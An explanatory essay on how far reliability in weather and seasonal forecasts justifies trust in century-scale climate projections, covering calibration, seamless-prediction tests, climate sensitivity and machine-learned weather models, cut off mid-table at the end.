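# Extending trust from weather forecasts to century-scale climate projections, and whether the same arguments hold for AI world models

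## Why can a century-scale projection not be checked the way a weather forecast is?

A weather forecast describes the atmosphere at a particular place and time, such as rain in Lyon on Thursday afternoon, or a 70 per cent chance of it. A climate projection estimates how the statistics of weather will change if greenhouse gases and other drivers follow a stated path. It might give the average summer temperature of southern France over the 2090s, or the yearly number of heatwaves above some threshold, but not the weather on any given day.

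Simpson, Shaw and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations* that forecasters and climate scientists use much the same tool. A numerical model divides the atmosphere and ocean into a grid of boxes and solves the equations of fluid motion and heat for every box, one short time step after another. The boxes are typically tens of kilometres wide or more. Convective clouds range from centimetres to hundreds of kilometres, according to *Machine Learning for the Physics of Climate* (Bracco, Brajart and colleagues, 2024), so the grid misses many of them. Modellers represent processes too small for the grid with simplified formulas called parameterizations. The constants in such a formula may be wrong, which adjustment can fix. The equation may also have the wrong form, which is a structural error that no choice of constants removes.

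### Chaos and the two-week limit

The atmosphere is chaotic, so two states that differ by less than any instrument could detect will eventually develop into different weather. How soon depends on how fast small differences grow. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early circulation model doubled every five days. At that rate, an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks.

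If errors simply doubled at a steady rate, forecasts would have no absolute time limit, because each halving of the error in the starting data would add another five days. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a reason to expect a limit. Where motion occurs on many scales at once, errors in the smallest eddies grow fastest and spread to larger ones, so each improvement in the data adds less time than the one before, and the total stays finite however good the data become. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense. Later experiments with better models moved the limit only modestly, to between 15 and 20 days outside the tropics and a little over 20 within them.

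Work with AI weather models has reopened the question of how far ahead weather can be predicted. Vonich and Hakim took GraphCast, a neural network trained on past weather, and searched for the starting state from which it would best reproduce the weather that followed, for each of 732 start times in 2020. Error at ten days fell by 86 per cent on average, and some skill lasted to 33 days. Forecasters could not do this in real time, because the search uses the weather being forecast. When they fed the same starting states to a second network, Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at only 21 per cent, so much of the gain probably came from starting states that offset GraphCast's faults. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, a follow-up by Vonich and Hakim (2026), supports that reading, because small corrections to the network's weights reduced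 the error by a similar amount with the starting state unchanged.

These networks may also be unable to measure the limit. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found no strict butterfly effect in the AI weather models they trained, and traced its absence to training data that leave out small, fast motions. They then ran four published versions of Pangu-Weather with time steps ranging from 24 hours to one hour. With shorter steps, errors grew more like they do in physics-based models, but the useful range of the forecast dropped from 9.3 days to 2.0. The exact limit for the atmosphere is therefore less settled than textbooks suggest. But the dispute is about weeks, and nobody expects to forecast individual days decades ahead.

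### What chaos leaves predictable

Chaos makes the order of weather events unpredictable, but the planet's energy budget limits how much the weather can vary. In January nobody can predict whether 10 July will be hot in Lyon, but anyone can predict that July will be warmer than January. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses this comparison in *What is the Relationship between Climate Change and Weather?* (2007). It also points out that nobody can predict the age at which a particular man will die, but the average age of death for men in industrialised countries is predictable, at about 75.

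Greenhouse gases work on the budget too. A forcing is a change in the Earth's energy balance imposed from outside the climate system, in watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air amounts to a forcing of roughly 4. The planet then warms, and the warming sets off feedbacks, changes that add to it or reduce it. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas. Clouds can push either way. The simplest account of all this fits in one line:

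N = F − λT

Here F is the forcing, T is the warming so far, and λ is the extra heat the planet sheds to space for each degree of warming once feedbacks have acted. N is the heat still flowing in, nearly all of which goes into the oceans.

Once the oceans have finished warming, N is zero and T equals F/λ. The equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) is the eventual global warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. With F at 4 and λ at 1.3, it is about 3.1°C. The transient climate response (TCR) is the warming at the moment carbon dioxide has doubled under a steady rise of 1 per cent a year, which takes about 70 years. If the oceans are still absorbing 1.4 watts per square metre at that point, the warming is (4 − 1.4)/1.3, or 2.0°C. The formula also shows why clouds cause so much trouble, since lowering λ from 1.3 to 0.8 raises ECS from about 3°C to 5°C.

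Real models differ in their values of λ. Since 1995, the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) has had modelling centres run the same experiments so that anyone can compare the results. The models in its CMIP6 round differ widely in ECS. A collection of runs like this is called an ensemble. CMIP's ensembles include many models and show how their results differ. Other ensembles run one model repeatedly from slightly different starting states, to separate its response to forcing from chaotic variability.

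### More than initial conditions against boundary conditions

Weather forecasting is usually described as an initial-condition problem and climate projection as a boundary-condition problem. *Reservoir Computing as a Tool for Climate Predictability Studies* (2021) traces the distinction to Lorenz, who in 1975 separated predictability of the first kind, which comes from knowing the present state, from predictability of the second kind, which comes from knowing the external forcing. The distinction explains why chaos doesn't rule out climate projections, but not why they can't be checked the way weather forecasts can.

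Seasonal forecasts give the odds of events such as a wet summer a few months ahead. Most of their skill comes from slowly changing conditions at the edge of the atmosphere, above all the temperature of the tropical Pacific, yet forecasters can score them every season.

The starting state also never completely stops affecting a projection. Stainforth, Allen and colleagues (2007), in *Confidence, uncertainty and decision-support relevance in climate predictions*, examined 49 runs of one model that differed only in their starting states. Winter rainfall around the Mediterranean, averaged over eight years, still varied across a range of about 17 per cent. Chaos causes that range, so better data would not shrink it. Better data on the temperature and salinity of the deep ocean could, however, narrow projections some decades ahead, because the effects of the ocean's starting state fade slowly.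 A model under changing forcing also has no fixed set of statistics to settle into. *The evolution of a non-autonomous chaotic system under non-periodic forcing* (2023) found that, in a small chaotic system, the spread of possible outcomes depended both on knowledge of the starting state and on how fast the forcing changed.

The largest difference is that a century-scale projection concerns a planet under conditions nobody has observed. For this reason, *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) describes the gap between weather and climate as more than a difference in lead time or the contrast between initial and boundary conditions.

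### Reliability and skill

Most useful forecasts are probabilities. If a forecaster gives rain a 70 per cent chance and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been a good one. Weisheimer and Palmer (2013), in *On the Reliability of Seasonal Climate Forecasts*, explain that observation cannot normally verify or falsify a single probability forecast. Only a set of them can be tested. A forecasting system is reliable if, for example, an event happens on about 80 per cent of the occasions when the system gave it an 80 per cent chance. Machine-learning researchers call this property calibration.

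Suppose three forecasters predict rain for 1,000 days in a town where it rains on 300 of them. Anna and Ben can distinguish the same four kinds of day. Carl cannot, so he gives the long-run average chance of rain every day.

| Days | Days with rain | Observed frequency | Anna's forecast | Ben's forecast | Carl's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 10% | 10% | 0% | 30% |
| 200 | 60 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
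| 100 | 50 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| 200 | 140 | 70% | 70% | 100% | 30% |

A reliability diagram plots observed frequency against forecast probability. Anna's four points lie on the diagonal, so her forecasts are perfectly reliable. Ben is overconfident, because it rained on a tenth of the days when he ruled rain out and stayed dry on nearly a third of the days when he was certain of rain. Carl's only point, at 30 per cent on both axes, also lies exactly on the diagonal, but he always forecasts the town's average frequency of rain, which the town already knew.

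Reliability does not measure skill, which is how much better a forecast does than a simple baseline such as the long-run average. One common measure of skill starts from the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. Carl scores 0.210, Ben 0.177 and Anna 0.154, where lower is better. Anna's score is 27 per cent lower than Carl's, and Ben's is 16 per cent lower. Ben is unreliable but still more skilful than Carl, who is reliable but has no skill. Even so, a user who bets money on Ben's certainties could do worse than one who listens to Carl.

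The same forecasting system can be reliable for one region and season and misleading for another. Weisheimer and Palmer scored seasonal hindcasts (runs over past periods whose outcome is already known) from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, covering 1981 to 2010. The probabilities for warm winters in the Sahel were reliable to within sampling error, but dry summers in northern Europe tended to occur less often when the forecast probability was higher. Identifying this difference required three decades of cases.

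### Many forecasts, one planet

Weather services can check many forecasts against what happened. A centre that issues two ten-day global forecasts a day can score about 7,300 daily fields in a year. Neighbouring days have similar weather, so there are fewer independent tests than that, but there are still many, and they cover all seasons and most kinds of weather. When forecasters change a formula, they learn within months whether it helped.

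Climate projections can be checked against very few cases. With the commonly used thirty-year averages, the period since 1850 contains five complete, separate cases, all from one planet with one history. Beucler and colleagues also stress that the various forcings changed together. Greenhouse gases, which warm, and aerosols, fine particles that mostly cool by reflecting sunlight, both increased with industry, and there is no second Earth where only one of them did.

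Stainforth and colleagues argued in 2007 that weather forecasting is close to interpolation, because each new case resembles others in an archive of past forecasts and outcomes, whereas climate projection is extrapolation. A climate model also goes out of use long before the date it projects. Even if a system were known to be reliable for the twentieth century, they argued, its reliability for the twenty-first could not be demonstrated. They made a partial exception for global mean temperature, where much simpler energy-balance calculations support the complex models. Simpson and colleagues judge that the signal of climate change is now clear in many features of the climate system. Modellers therefore have more to test against than they did in 2007, but they still have no observation of a world with twice the carbon dioxide.

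The difficulty has a general form. A model earns trust on cases drawn from one distribution, call it P, and people use it on cases drawn from another, Q. Write e(x) for the model's error on a case x. Testing estimates the average of e(x) over P, while the user needs the average over Q. If every kind of case in Q also turns up now and then in P, statisticians can reweight the test results:

average error in use = Σ P(x) · [Q(x)/P(x)] · e(x)

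A forecaster who has seen few storms can give each one more weight. But if a case never occurs in P, the weighting ratio divides by zero, and a million more tests from P would not help. The modern record, for example, contains no atmosphere with 800 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Extending trust to such a case requires a further premise, about the world or the model, that the test scores do not contain. The argument from seamless prediction, for instance, relies on the premise that the fast processes that determine tomorrow's forecast, such as cloud formation, also influence warming over a century.

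### Confirmation without verification

The classic argument that no amount of evidence can prove a climate model correct comes from Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*. Proof is possible in a closed system, such as a piece of mathematics, where the meaning of every symbol is fixed. A model of a natural system is open because its input data are incomplete, its grid averages away fine structure, and its measurements depend on assumptions of their own. It remains open even when its output matches observations. Someone who promises to stay at home if it rains may also stay at home in sunshine, so finding them at home doesn't prove that it is raining. Similarly, a correct prediction doesn't prove that the model is correct, because a different model might have made the same prediction.

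The energy-budget formula shows how a model can match past warming because its errors cancel. Suppose two models both match an observed warming of 1.2°C, with 0.8 watts per square metre still entering the oceans. In the first, aerosols cool weakly, the total forcing so far is 2.6, and λ is 1.5. In the second, aerosols cool strongly, the forcing is 2.0, and λ is 1.0. For a doubling of carbon dioxide, the first gives 2.7°C of warming and the second 4.0°C. At least one of them is wrong about both aerosols and feedbacks, but we cannot tell which from the temperature record alone.

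Oreskes and colleagues are equally wary of tuning, the adjustment of uncertain parameters until a model matches chosen observations. Modellers sometimes hold back part of the data as a test, but if the model does badly they tend to adjust it again, which makes the held-back data part of the tuning. Observations can still confirm a model by degrees. The more observations it matches, and the more varied they are, the more probable it is that the ideas in the model are sound.

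This argument is persuasive, but it proves less about climate than readers sometimes assume. Weather models are open systems too, and nobody has verified one or ever will, yet people reasonably plan harvests and flights by them. Weather forecasts and climate projections differ in how much confirmation they have and in how closely the confirming cases resemble the ones that matter. Partly for this reason, many philosophers of science now ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose rather than whether it is true.

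### AI world models

Oreskes and colleagues remarked in passing that the same limits probably apply to many artificial-intelligence models. Here, an AI world model means a learned system that gives probabilities for statements about the world, including statements nobody can check soon. In robotics, the term often has the narrower meaning of a network that simulates an agent's surroundings. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes one design, a Predictor that takes a true-or-false statement in ordinary language, together with a context, and estimates how probable the statement is given the training data. One intended use is to estimate the chance that another AI system's action would cause a specified harm, before that system acts.

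Such a system faces the full transfer problem, because developers can score it on questions whose answers are known but want to use it for questions whose answers will come too late. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that honest probabilities can still be wrong, since the ideal answer that the Predictor approximates can itself be mistaken if the data are insufficient or the starting assumptions are bad. They also describe a neural network's quick, direct predictions as potentially incoherent, and brittle on cases unlike those it was trained on.

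## Does reliability in short forecasts carry over to long projections?

Seamless prediction means using one model, or one set of physical formulas, for forecasts from days to centuries. With this approach, every weather forecast tests formulas that are also used in projections for 2100. The IPCC noted in its 2007 assessment that scientists can test climate models by starting them from observed conditions and running them as forecasts. In *Toward seamless prediction* (2008), Palmer, Doblas-Reyes and colleagues also proposed using such tests to correct climate projections.

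After two dry winters in southern England between 2004 and 2006, Weisheimer, Palmer and colleagues (2007), in *Reliability of Climate-Change Projections of Precipitation*, asked whether the country needed a national water grid. Climate models broadly agreed that wet winters would become more common in northern Europe, but models can agree because they share a fault, and the spread between them cannot reveal it. In a 2008 lecture, *Towards the Seamless Prediction of Weather and Climate*, Palmer gave the example of blocking, in which a stationary area of high pressure diverts storms for days or weeks. The models had shared biases in simulating it.

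The argument for using seasonal forecasts to find such errors has three steps:

1. Clouds, convection and other fast processes act within hours, and they also help to determine how a region's climate responds to greenhouse gases.
2. A model that represents these processes badly will make errors in short forecasts, where observations can expose them.
3. If a model's seasonal forecasts for a region are unreliable, its climate projections for that region are probably unreliable too, and users should discount them accordingly.

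The journal that published the proposal illustrated it on the cover with a chain running from human emissions to climate change. Rodwell's *The benefits of a seamless approach to prediction* describes the links as fast physics, connections between distant parts of the atmosphere, and interactions with the oceans, ice and living things. A projection is only as good as the weakest link. Palmer and his co-authors therefore called seasonal reliability a necessary but not sufficient condition for a reliable projection, since there can be other reasons to doubt a projection even when the seasonal forecasts are good.

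### Turning a reliability diagram into a discount

Seasonal forecasters commonly sort past seasons into a driest third, a middle third and a wettest third, so the long-run chance of a dry season is 1/3 by definition. To measure reliability, they fit a straight line through the points of a reliability diagram, giving more weight to the probabilities the system issued most often. A slope of 1 means the probabilities are reliable. With a slope of 0.4, the observed frequency rises by only 4 percentage points when the forecast probability rises by 10 points.

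The calibration assumes that the same slope applies to the climate projection. If the line passes through the long-run average, the calculation is:

calibrated probability = 1/3 + slope × (projected probability − 1/3)

Suppose a model projects a probability of 0.60 that a summer late this century will be dry by today's standards. With a slope of 0.4, the calibrated probability is 1/3 + 0.4 × (0.60 − 0.33), or about 0.44. Planners would still expect more dry summers than today, but about 44% of summers instead of 60%. If a reservoir is worth building only when more than half of summers are dry, they would build it based on the original projection but not the calibrated one.

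Weisheimer and Palmer sorted seasonal forecasts into five categories by slope. Because thirty years of hindcasts leave the slope uncertain, they resampled the data 1,000 times and used the range that contained 75 per cent of the results.

| Category | Range of plausible slopes | Usefulness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Includes 1 and stays above 0.5 | Perfectly reliable, within sampling error | Warm winters in the Sahel |
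| 4 | Stays above 0.5 but excludes 1 | Still very useful | Wet summers in East Africa |
| 3 | Positive, but extends below 0.5 | Marginally useful | Dry winters in West Africa |
| 2 | Includes 0 | Not useful | Dry summers in southern Europe |
| 1 | Negative | Dangerously useless | Dry summers in northern Europe |

The boundary at 0.5 comes from the Brier score. When the slope is below 0.5, the observed frequency lies closer to the long-run average than to the forecast, so always forecasting the long-run average would have scored better. Temperature forecasts fell most often into category 4 and rainfall forecasts into category 3.

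Some of the weakest seasonal forecasts are for places where climate models project change with high probability. In his 2008 lecture, Palmer showed that climate models gave strong probabilities for changes in dry winters over northern Europe. Seasonal forecasts of such winters had poor reliability, so he discounted the projections. The European Centre's later seasonal system did no better, and Weisheimer and Palmer put its forecasts of these winters in category 2.

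There are several reasons not to take the calibrated numbers too literally. The slope is an estimate, and if it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7, the calibrated probability in the example could be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.52. Weisheimer and Palmer also warned that thirty years is a small sample, and that a correction fitted to it may not produce reliable forecasts on new cases. In category 1, where the slope is negative, the formula would absurdly turn a projected increase in dry summers into a decrease, so it makes more sense to ignore the projection or find out what is wrong with the model.

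The first demonstration also departed from the third step of the argument, which concerns seasonal forecasts and projections *from the same model*. Palmer and colleagues took the slopes from DEMETER, a European set of seasonal forecasts from several models, and applied them to the collection of climate models behind the IPCC's 2007 report. This adds the assumption that both collections have similar faults.

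### Is short-range reliability really necessary?

Scaife, Buontempo and colleagues (2009) objected to the proposal in a comment also titled *Toward seamless prediction*. The researchers who had proposed it maintained in a published reply that the condition is necessary but not sufficient.

Few people would dispute that reliable seasonal forecasts are not enough to establish that a model's long-term projections are reliable. It is harder to defend the claim that they are necessary, because a seasonal forecast can fail for reasons largely unrelated to the response to greenhouse gases. The forecast may start from a poor estimate of the ocean or the stratosphere. Or the model may put the effect of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, in the wrong part of Europe, while correctly simulating how warmer air carries more moisture. Its seasonal rainfall forecasts for Europe would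 then be unreliable, and the calibration would discount a sound projection of heavier rain. A reliability diagram shows the size of an error but not its cause, so justifying the discount requires separate evidence that the same process causes errors at both time ranges.

Reliability can also be too easy to achieve. A forecaster who gives the long-run average every day, like Carl in the earlier example, never needs correcting. A reliable system doesn't have to contain the physics that matters for a warmer climate either. *Seasonal forecasting using the GenCast probabilistic machine learning model* (2025) reports that a neural network trained on past weather, given realistic ocean conditions, produced more reliable seasonal temperature probabilities than the European Centre's physics-based system.

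These objections don't rule out a more modest argument, that poor seasonal reliability is evidence against a projection to the extent that the same process causes errors in both the seasonal forecasts and the projection. This needs to be tested for particular regions and processes.

### A test with a stand-in for the future

Nobody can yet compare a calibrated projection for 2090 with the climate of 2090. Matsueda, Weisheimer and Palmer (2016), in *Calibrating Climate Change Time-Slice Projections with Estimates of Seasonal Forecast Reliability*, therefore used a detailed model as a substitute for reality. They ran a Japanese atmospheric model with grid spacings of 180 km, typical of climate models at the time, and 20 km, typical of weather forecasting. They treated the 20 km results as the truth for both 1979–2003 and 2075–2099. Both versions used the same sea surface temperatures and sea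 ice, so the experiment tested fast atmospheric processes but not the ocean.

The team then applied the proposed method, using the 180 km version to make hindcasts of each summer and winter from 1979 to 2003, with 21 runs per season. They scored its rainfall probabilities against the 20 km version. Most of the forecasts across 21 land regions fell into category 3. For the late twenty-first century, the 180 km version projected much more frequent dry summers over large parts of Europe, while the 20 km version showed only a weak signal.

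Calibration reduced the error (the root-mean-square difference between the two versions' probabilities) in all 21 regions, and by more in summer than in winter. The largest reduction, 34 per cent, was for dry summers around the Mediterranean, where the two versions had disagreed most.

The reduction in error in every region is less impressive than it sounds, because the team chose the strength of the correction using the same fine projection they used to measure the error. The strength could range from zero, which leaves the projection unchanged, to one, which applies the full correction implied by the seasonal forecasts. In the earlier example, full strength turns 0.60 into 0.44 and half strength turns it into about 0.50. For each region and type of season, the team picked the strength that brought the coarse projection closest to the fine one. Because zero was an option, the error could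 not rise in any region.

Some improvement was likely even if the seasonal forecasts had contained no useful information, because shrinking noisy estimates towards an average usually helps. Suppose the coarse and fine versions produce changes of similar size, but their spatial patterns have a correlation of only 0.6. Multiplying the coarse version's changes by about 0.6 then gives the best fit to the fine version's changes. The experiment supports the seamless argument only if it shows that seasonal forecasts predict *how much* to shrink.

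The results on that question are mixed. For the Mediterranean, the full correction worked best in three of the four cases (wet and dry summers and winters) and 0.9 of it worked best in the fourth, so the seasonal forecasts indicated about the right correction there, at least within the range allowed. In summer, most regions did best with more than half the full correction. In winter, eastern North America and the Amazon did best with no correction, and their seasonal forecasts were already in categories 5 and 4 and needed little. These results fit the argument. But Matsueda and colleagues found no apparent connection between a region's reliability category before calibration and the size of the improvement, though a user would hope for one.

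The winter results also illustrate the earlier objection about causes. The team had to start their hindcasts from estimates of the real atmosphere because the 20 km run had not saved enough variables to start them. They suspected that this explained the smaller gains in winter, when European weather depends more on the starting state. If so, part of the measured unreliability was unrelated to the model's response to warming.

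The experiment shows that pulling a coarse model's rainfall projections towards today's odds can bring them closer to a finer model's projections, sometimes by a lot, and that the full seasonal correction was about right in the region where the models disagreed most. It does not show how well the method would work with the correction's strength fixed in advance. A stricter test would apply the full correction everywhere, or choose the strength using half the regions and score it on the other half. It would also use an unrelated model as the stand-in for truth, because two versions of one model share many faults.

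### Errors in the first six hours

By the end of a season, an error in a model's clouds has affected its winds, which have affected its clouds again, and it is hard to tell which formula was at fault. Rodwell and Palmer (2007), in *Using NWP to assess climate models*, avoided much of this problem by looking at the first six hours of a forecast. (NWP stands for numerical weather prediction.)

Their method uses something weather centres do anyway. Every six hours, a centre combines its latest short forecast with new observations to produce an analysis, its best estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. The difference between the analysis and the forecast is the correction that the observations call for. With unbiased observations and a perfect model, these corrections would average out to about zero over many cycles. If a model keeps cooling the upper air over the Amazon, however, the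 observations will keep pulling it back. Over a long series of forecasts:

average correction ≈ −(average drift of the model between corrections)

Systematic drift therefore measures how badly the model's formulas are out of balance when the atmosphere is close to its true state. Errors in two formulas could still offset each other, but they would have to cancel at every height and in every part of the world, which is much less likely than cancelling in a global average.

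Rodwell and Palmer applied this to one of the more alarming results of the time. The climateprediction.net project had run 2,017 altered versions of a British climate model on volunteers' home computers, and their equilibrium climate sensitivities ranged from about 2°C to nearly 12°C. The project compared each version with the present-day climate and found no reason to reject any of them. Every version with a sensitivity above 6°C shared a fivefold reduction in the entrainment rate, which sets how much surrounding air mixes into a rising convective cloud. With less mixing, clouds keep more of their moisture and buoyancy and grow deeper.

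The two researchers made the same reduction in the European Centre's forecasting model, and produced a separate series of analyses with each version so that none had an unfair advantage. They then ran four forecasts a day for a month. With the reduction, temperature drift, averaged over the globe, rose from the standard model's 0.38°C per day to 0.61°C. A combined score for temperature, humidity and wind, where lower is better, rose from 0.90 to 1.27. Tripling the entrainment rate instead gave 0.94, and a typical change the Centre was considering for its cloud formulas gave 0.89.

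The altered model still did well enough on the usual test, simulating the climate from 1962 to 2000. Its error was 39 per cent larger than the standard model's, but smaller than that of some versions that climateprediction.net had accepted. Its five-day weather forecasts were clearly worse than the standard model's overall, but by the fifth day its January rainfall over the Amazon was 6.1 mm a day, closer to the observed 7.1 mm than the standard model's 5.8 mm. Other processes had adjusted and masked the effect of the bad convection on rainfall. A model can thus simulate the present climate acceptably with formulas that are plainly wrong, and the resulting errors can show up in a six-hour test even when they don't in a forty-year average.

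One such test also needs only about 5 per cent of the computation required to simulate a century of climate. The effects of altering different processes add up almost linearly in the first few hours, so Rodwell and Palmer estimated that 1,275 runs could be used to assess about 15 billion combinations of the parameters they considered.

Rodwell later wrote that the maximum climate sensitivity could be halved if the same result held for the British model. The original test used a different model, in which the same parameter may not have the same effect. The 2007 paper also proposed a way to use drift to weight models when combining them. Under this scheme, the high-sensitivity version with reduced entrainment counts for less but stays in the ensemble, a milder penalty than the word "rejected" suggests. Its weight was 0.18, compared with 0.28 for the standard model. Equal weighting would have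 given each of the four versions tested 0.25.

### When short forecasts favoured the more sensitive model

The six-hour test had pointed towards lower sensitivity in 2007, but in 2020 it pointed towards higher sensitivity. The Met Office, the United Kingdom's weather service, had developed a new climate model for CMIP6, HadGEM3-GC3.1, with an equilibrium climate sensitivity of 5.5°C, up from 3.2°C in the previous version. Such a large increase made people suspect a mistake, and Rodwell notes that Williams and colleagues at the Met Office used the six-hour test to check the model's fast physics.

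Two changes accounted for nearly all of the difference in atmospheric feedbacks: a new treatment of aerosols and a formula that lets turbulence produce liquid water in clouds that contain both liquid and ice. When the climate warms, ice in such clouds turns to liquid, which makes the clouds brighter and offsets some of the warming. A model whose clouds already hold more liquid gets less of this offset, so it warms more.

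The team ran the model in forecast mode from December 2017 to February 2018, with both changes, with each one removed, and with both removed. The version with both changes had the lowest overall error score, 0.97. The score was 1.00 without the aerosol change, 1.01 without the cloud change, and 1.03 without either. Five-day forecasts also improved, and the simulated sunlight reflected by clouds over the Southern Ocean came closer to satellite measurements. The scientists had finalized the model and published its sensitivity before they ran the test, so nobody could have adjusted the model to pass it.

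Palmer discussed the result in *Nature* in June 2020, under the title "Short-term tests validate long-term estimates of climate change". He urged weather and climate centres to unify their systems so that more models could be tested this way. The title overstates the result. The differences in score were small, much smaller than those Rodwell and Palmer had found for reduced entrainment, and they came from a single season. The test favoured two changes to the model's formulas, but it did not test the figure of 5.5°C, which also depends on every other feedback in the model, including those from sea ice, which change too slowly to show up in six hours. The Met Office team acknowledged that a process the model represents poorly could still make its sensitivity wrong. Another high-sensitivity model, CESM2, failed to reproduce the last ice age, which suggests that this can happen.

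Still, the test made it less likely that the high sensitivity came from a mistake in the new cloud formulas, which one might reasonably have suspected beforehand. The same method had earlier produced evidence against high sensitivity, so it is hard to argue that it is biased toward one answer.

### Why slow processes escape

In 2019 Hannah Christensen and Judith Berner gave the seamless argument a theoretical basis in *From reliable weather forecasts to skilful climate response*. They drew on the fluctuation-dissipation theorem, a result from statistical physics that relates how a system responds to a small, steady push to how it recovers from its own random fluctuations. In its simplest form, for a system whose fluctuations follow a bell curve:

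response = push × (sum, over all future times, of the fraction of a fluctuation that remains)

A simple example is a single temperature that tends to return to normal with a time constant of 10 days. After 10 days, 37 per cent of any unusual warmth remains, and a steady push of 0.1°C per day eventually produces 1°C of warming. If a model wrongly has a time constant of 20 days, 61 per cent of the warmth remains after 10 days, and the same push produces 2°C. The overlong time constant makes the model's forecasts too persistent and its long-term response too large. Forecasters would notice the excess persistence within weeks and could infer from it that the long-term response is also too large.

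This gives the seamless argument a mechanism but also shows its limits. The sum runs over *all* future times. Suppose the memory is the ocean's, and is 30 years in reality but 60 in the model. The model's long-term response is again twice what it should be. Yet after a four-month seasonal forecast, 98.9 per cent of a fluctuation remains in reality and 99.4 per cent in the model, a difference too small to detect with any seasonal archive. The theorem also applies only to small pushes, and doubling carbon dioxide may not be small for processes with thresholds, such as the loss of sea ice.

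Heat uptake by the deep ocean, the retreat of ice sheets and changes in vegetation fall into this gap. Matsueda and colleagues said that extending their method to ocean processes would need models with a moving ocean. Forecasts for the next ten years, which start from the observed state of the ocean, offer a partial test, but they do not always agree with projections that don't start from an observed state. *Combination of Decadal Predictions and Climate Projections in Time* (2022) found that the inconsistencies were greatest in the North Atlantic, Greenland and northern Europe, and that a simple calibration reduced but did not eliminate them. Testing decadal forecasts also runs into the shortage of cases again, because sixty years contain only six separate decades.

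### The signal-to-noise paradox

The unreliable forecasts discussed so far have mostly been overconfident, and the remedy has been to discount them. Seasonal and decadal forecasts around the North Atlantic are often underconfident instead.

The North Atlantic Oscillation is a variation in the pressure difference between Iceland and the Azores, and it strongly affects whether a European winter is mild and wet or cold and dry. Forecasters predict it by averaging an ensemble of model runs, so that chaotic differences between the runs cancel and any common signal remains. If the model were perfect, the real winter would be like one more run, and the average would predict it about as well as it predicts any single run. In Met Office forecasts of the winters from 1993 to 2012, the ensemble average correlated at about 0.6 with the real winters but only about 0.2 with the individual runs. *A signal-to-noise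 paradox in climate science* (Scaife and Smith, 2018) reviews cases like this, in which a model predicts the real atmosphere better than it predicts its own runs.

Squaring the correlations gives the share of variation that is predictable, about 4 per cent in the model and 36 per cent in reality. The model seems to pick up the right signal but respond to it too weakly, so each run is mostly noise. With only twenty winters, the 95 per cent range for a correlation of 0.6 runs from about 0.2 to 0.8, so much of this result could be luck. But *North Atlantic climate far more predictable than models imply* (Smith and colleagues, 2020) reported the same pattern in decadal forecasts, which underestimated the predictable part of the oscillation by a factor of about ten.

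Because the models' signals are too weak, the calibration slope is greater than 1. A slope of 1.5 would raise a projected probability of 0.60 to 0.73, whereas the earlier slope of 0.4 lowered it to 0.44. The cause of the weak signals is still uncertain, and nobody has established whether models also respond too weakly to greenhouse gases in this region. If they do, the ensemble average for European winters understates the coming change in winds and rain, and planners who discount it will underprepare.

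## What happens when models trained on weather are asked about a different climate?

The seamless argument assumes that a model's short forecasts and long projections depend on the same physical formulas. Most machine-learned weather models contain no equations for clouds, radiation or fluid motion, yet several now beat the best physics-based systems at forecasts of a few days. If skill at short forecasts were enough to ensure good climate projections, these models should also simulate a warmer climate well.

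### From one step to a long run

Most of these models learn from ERA5, the European Centre's reanalysis, or reconstruction, of past weather. A neural network takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment, often along with the state just before it, and predicts the change over a fixed step, commonly six hours. Beucler and colleagues write this as:

next state = current state + f(current state, previous state)

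Here f is the network. Training compares each prediction with the reanalysis and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average error, usually squared. Feeding each output back in as the next input produces a longer forecast. A ten-day forecast takes 40 six-hour steps, and a century takes about 146,000.

Small errors accumulate over that many steps, and many weather networks drift from a realistic climate or become unstable after several months. ACE2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, addresses this partly through constraints that conserve the total mass of dry air and balance the moisture budget. Long runs also need information about the ocean. In most of the experiments below, researchers supplied the sea surface temperatures, so they tested how the atmosphere responds to the ocean but not how the ocean warms.

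### The historical climate

In *AIMIP Phase 1*, Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026) report the first results of the AI Model Intercomparison Project, which borrows its design from a standard test of physics-based models. Six groups submitted eight models and, with one small exception, trained them only on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014. They ran each model five times from late 1978 to 2024 using observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice, leaving the last ten years as an out-of-sample test.

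The organisers did not allow carbon dioxide as an input. Its concentration rises so steadily that a network can use it as a clock and memorise when particular events happened, such as the major El Niños.

The models reproduced much of the historical climate. Their averages were typically closer to ERA5 than those of GFDL-CM4, a conventional physics-based model, although nobody had tuned GFDL-CM4 to match ERA5. They also captured most of the response of temperature and rainfall to El Niño. Their day-to-day variability was 2 to 10 per cent too weak for most variables.

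The AI models did less well on warming. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (Baxter, Rucker and colleagues, 2026) reports that land in ERA5 warmed by 0.96°C between 1981 and 2014. The middle 90 per cent of runs from physics-based models showed warming of 0.63 to 1.06°C, while the same range for the AI models ran from a cooling of 0.28°C to a warming of 1.18°C. Across several measures of temperature and moisture trends, the AI models' spread was two to six times that of the physics-based models.

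The project also included runs with the sea surface 2°C and 4°C warmer everywhere. There are no observations of such a world, but physics-based models and theory both predict that land would warm more than the ocean. The table combines the results of Henn and colleagues with those of Baxter and colleagues.

| Model | How it produces a long run | Historical warming | Land temperature with a warmer ocean |
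|---|---|---|---|
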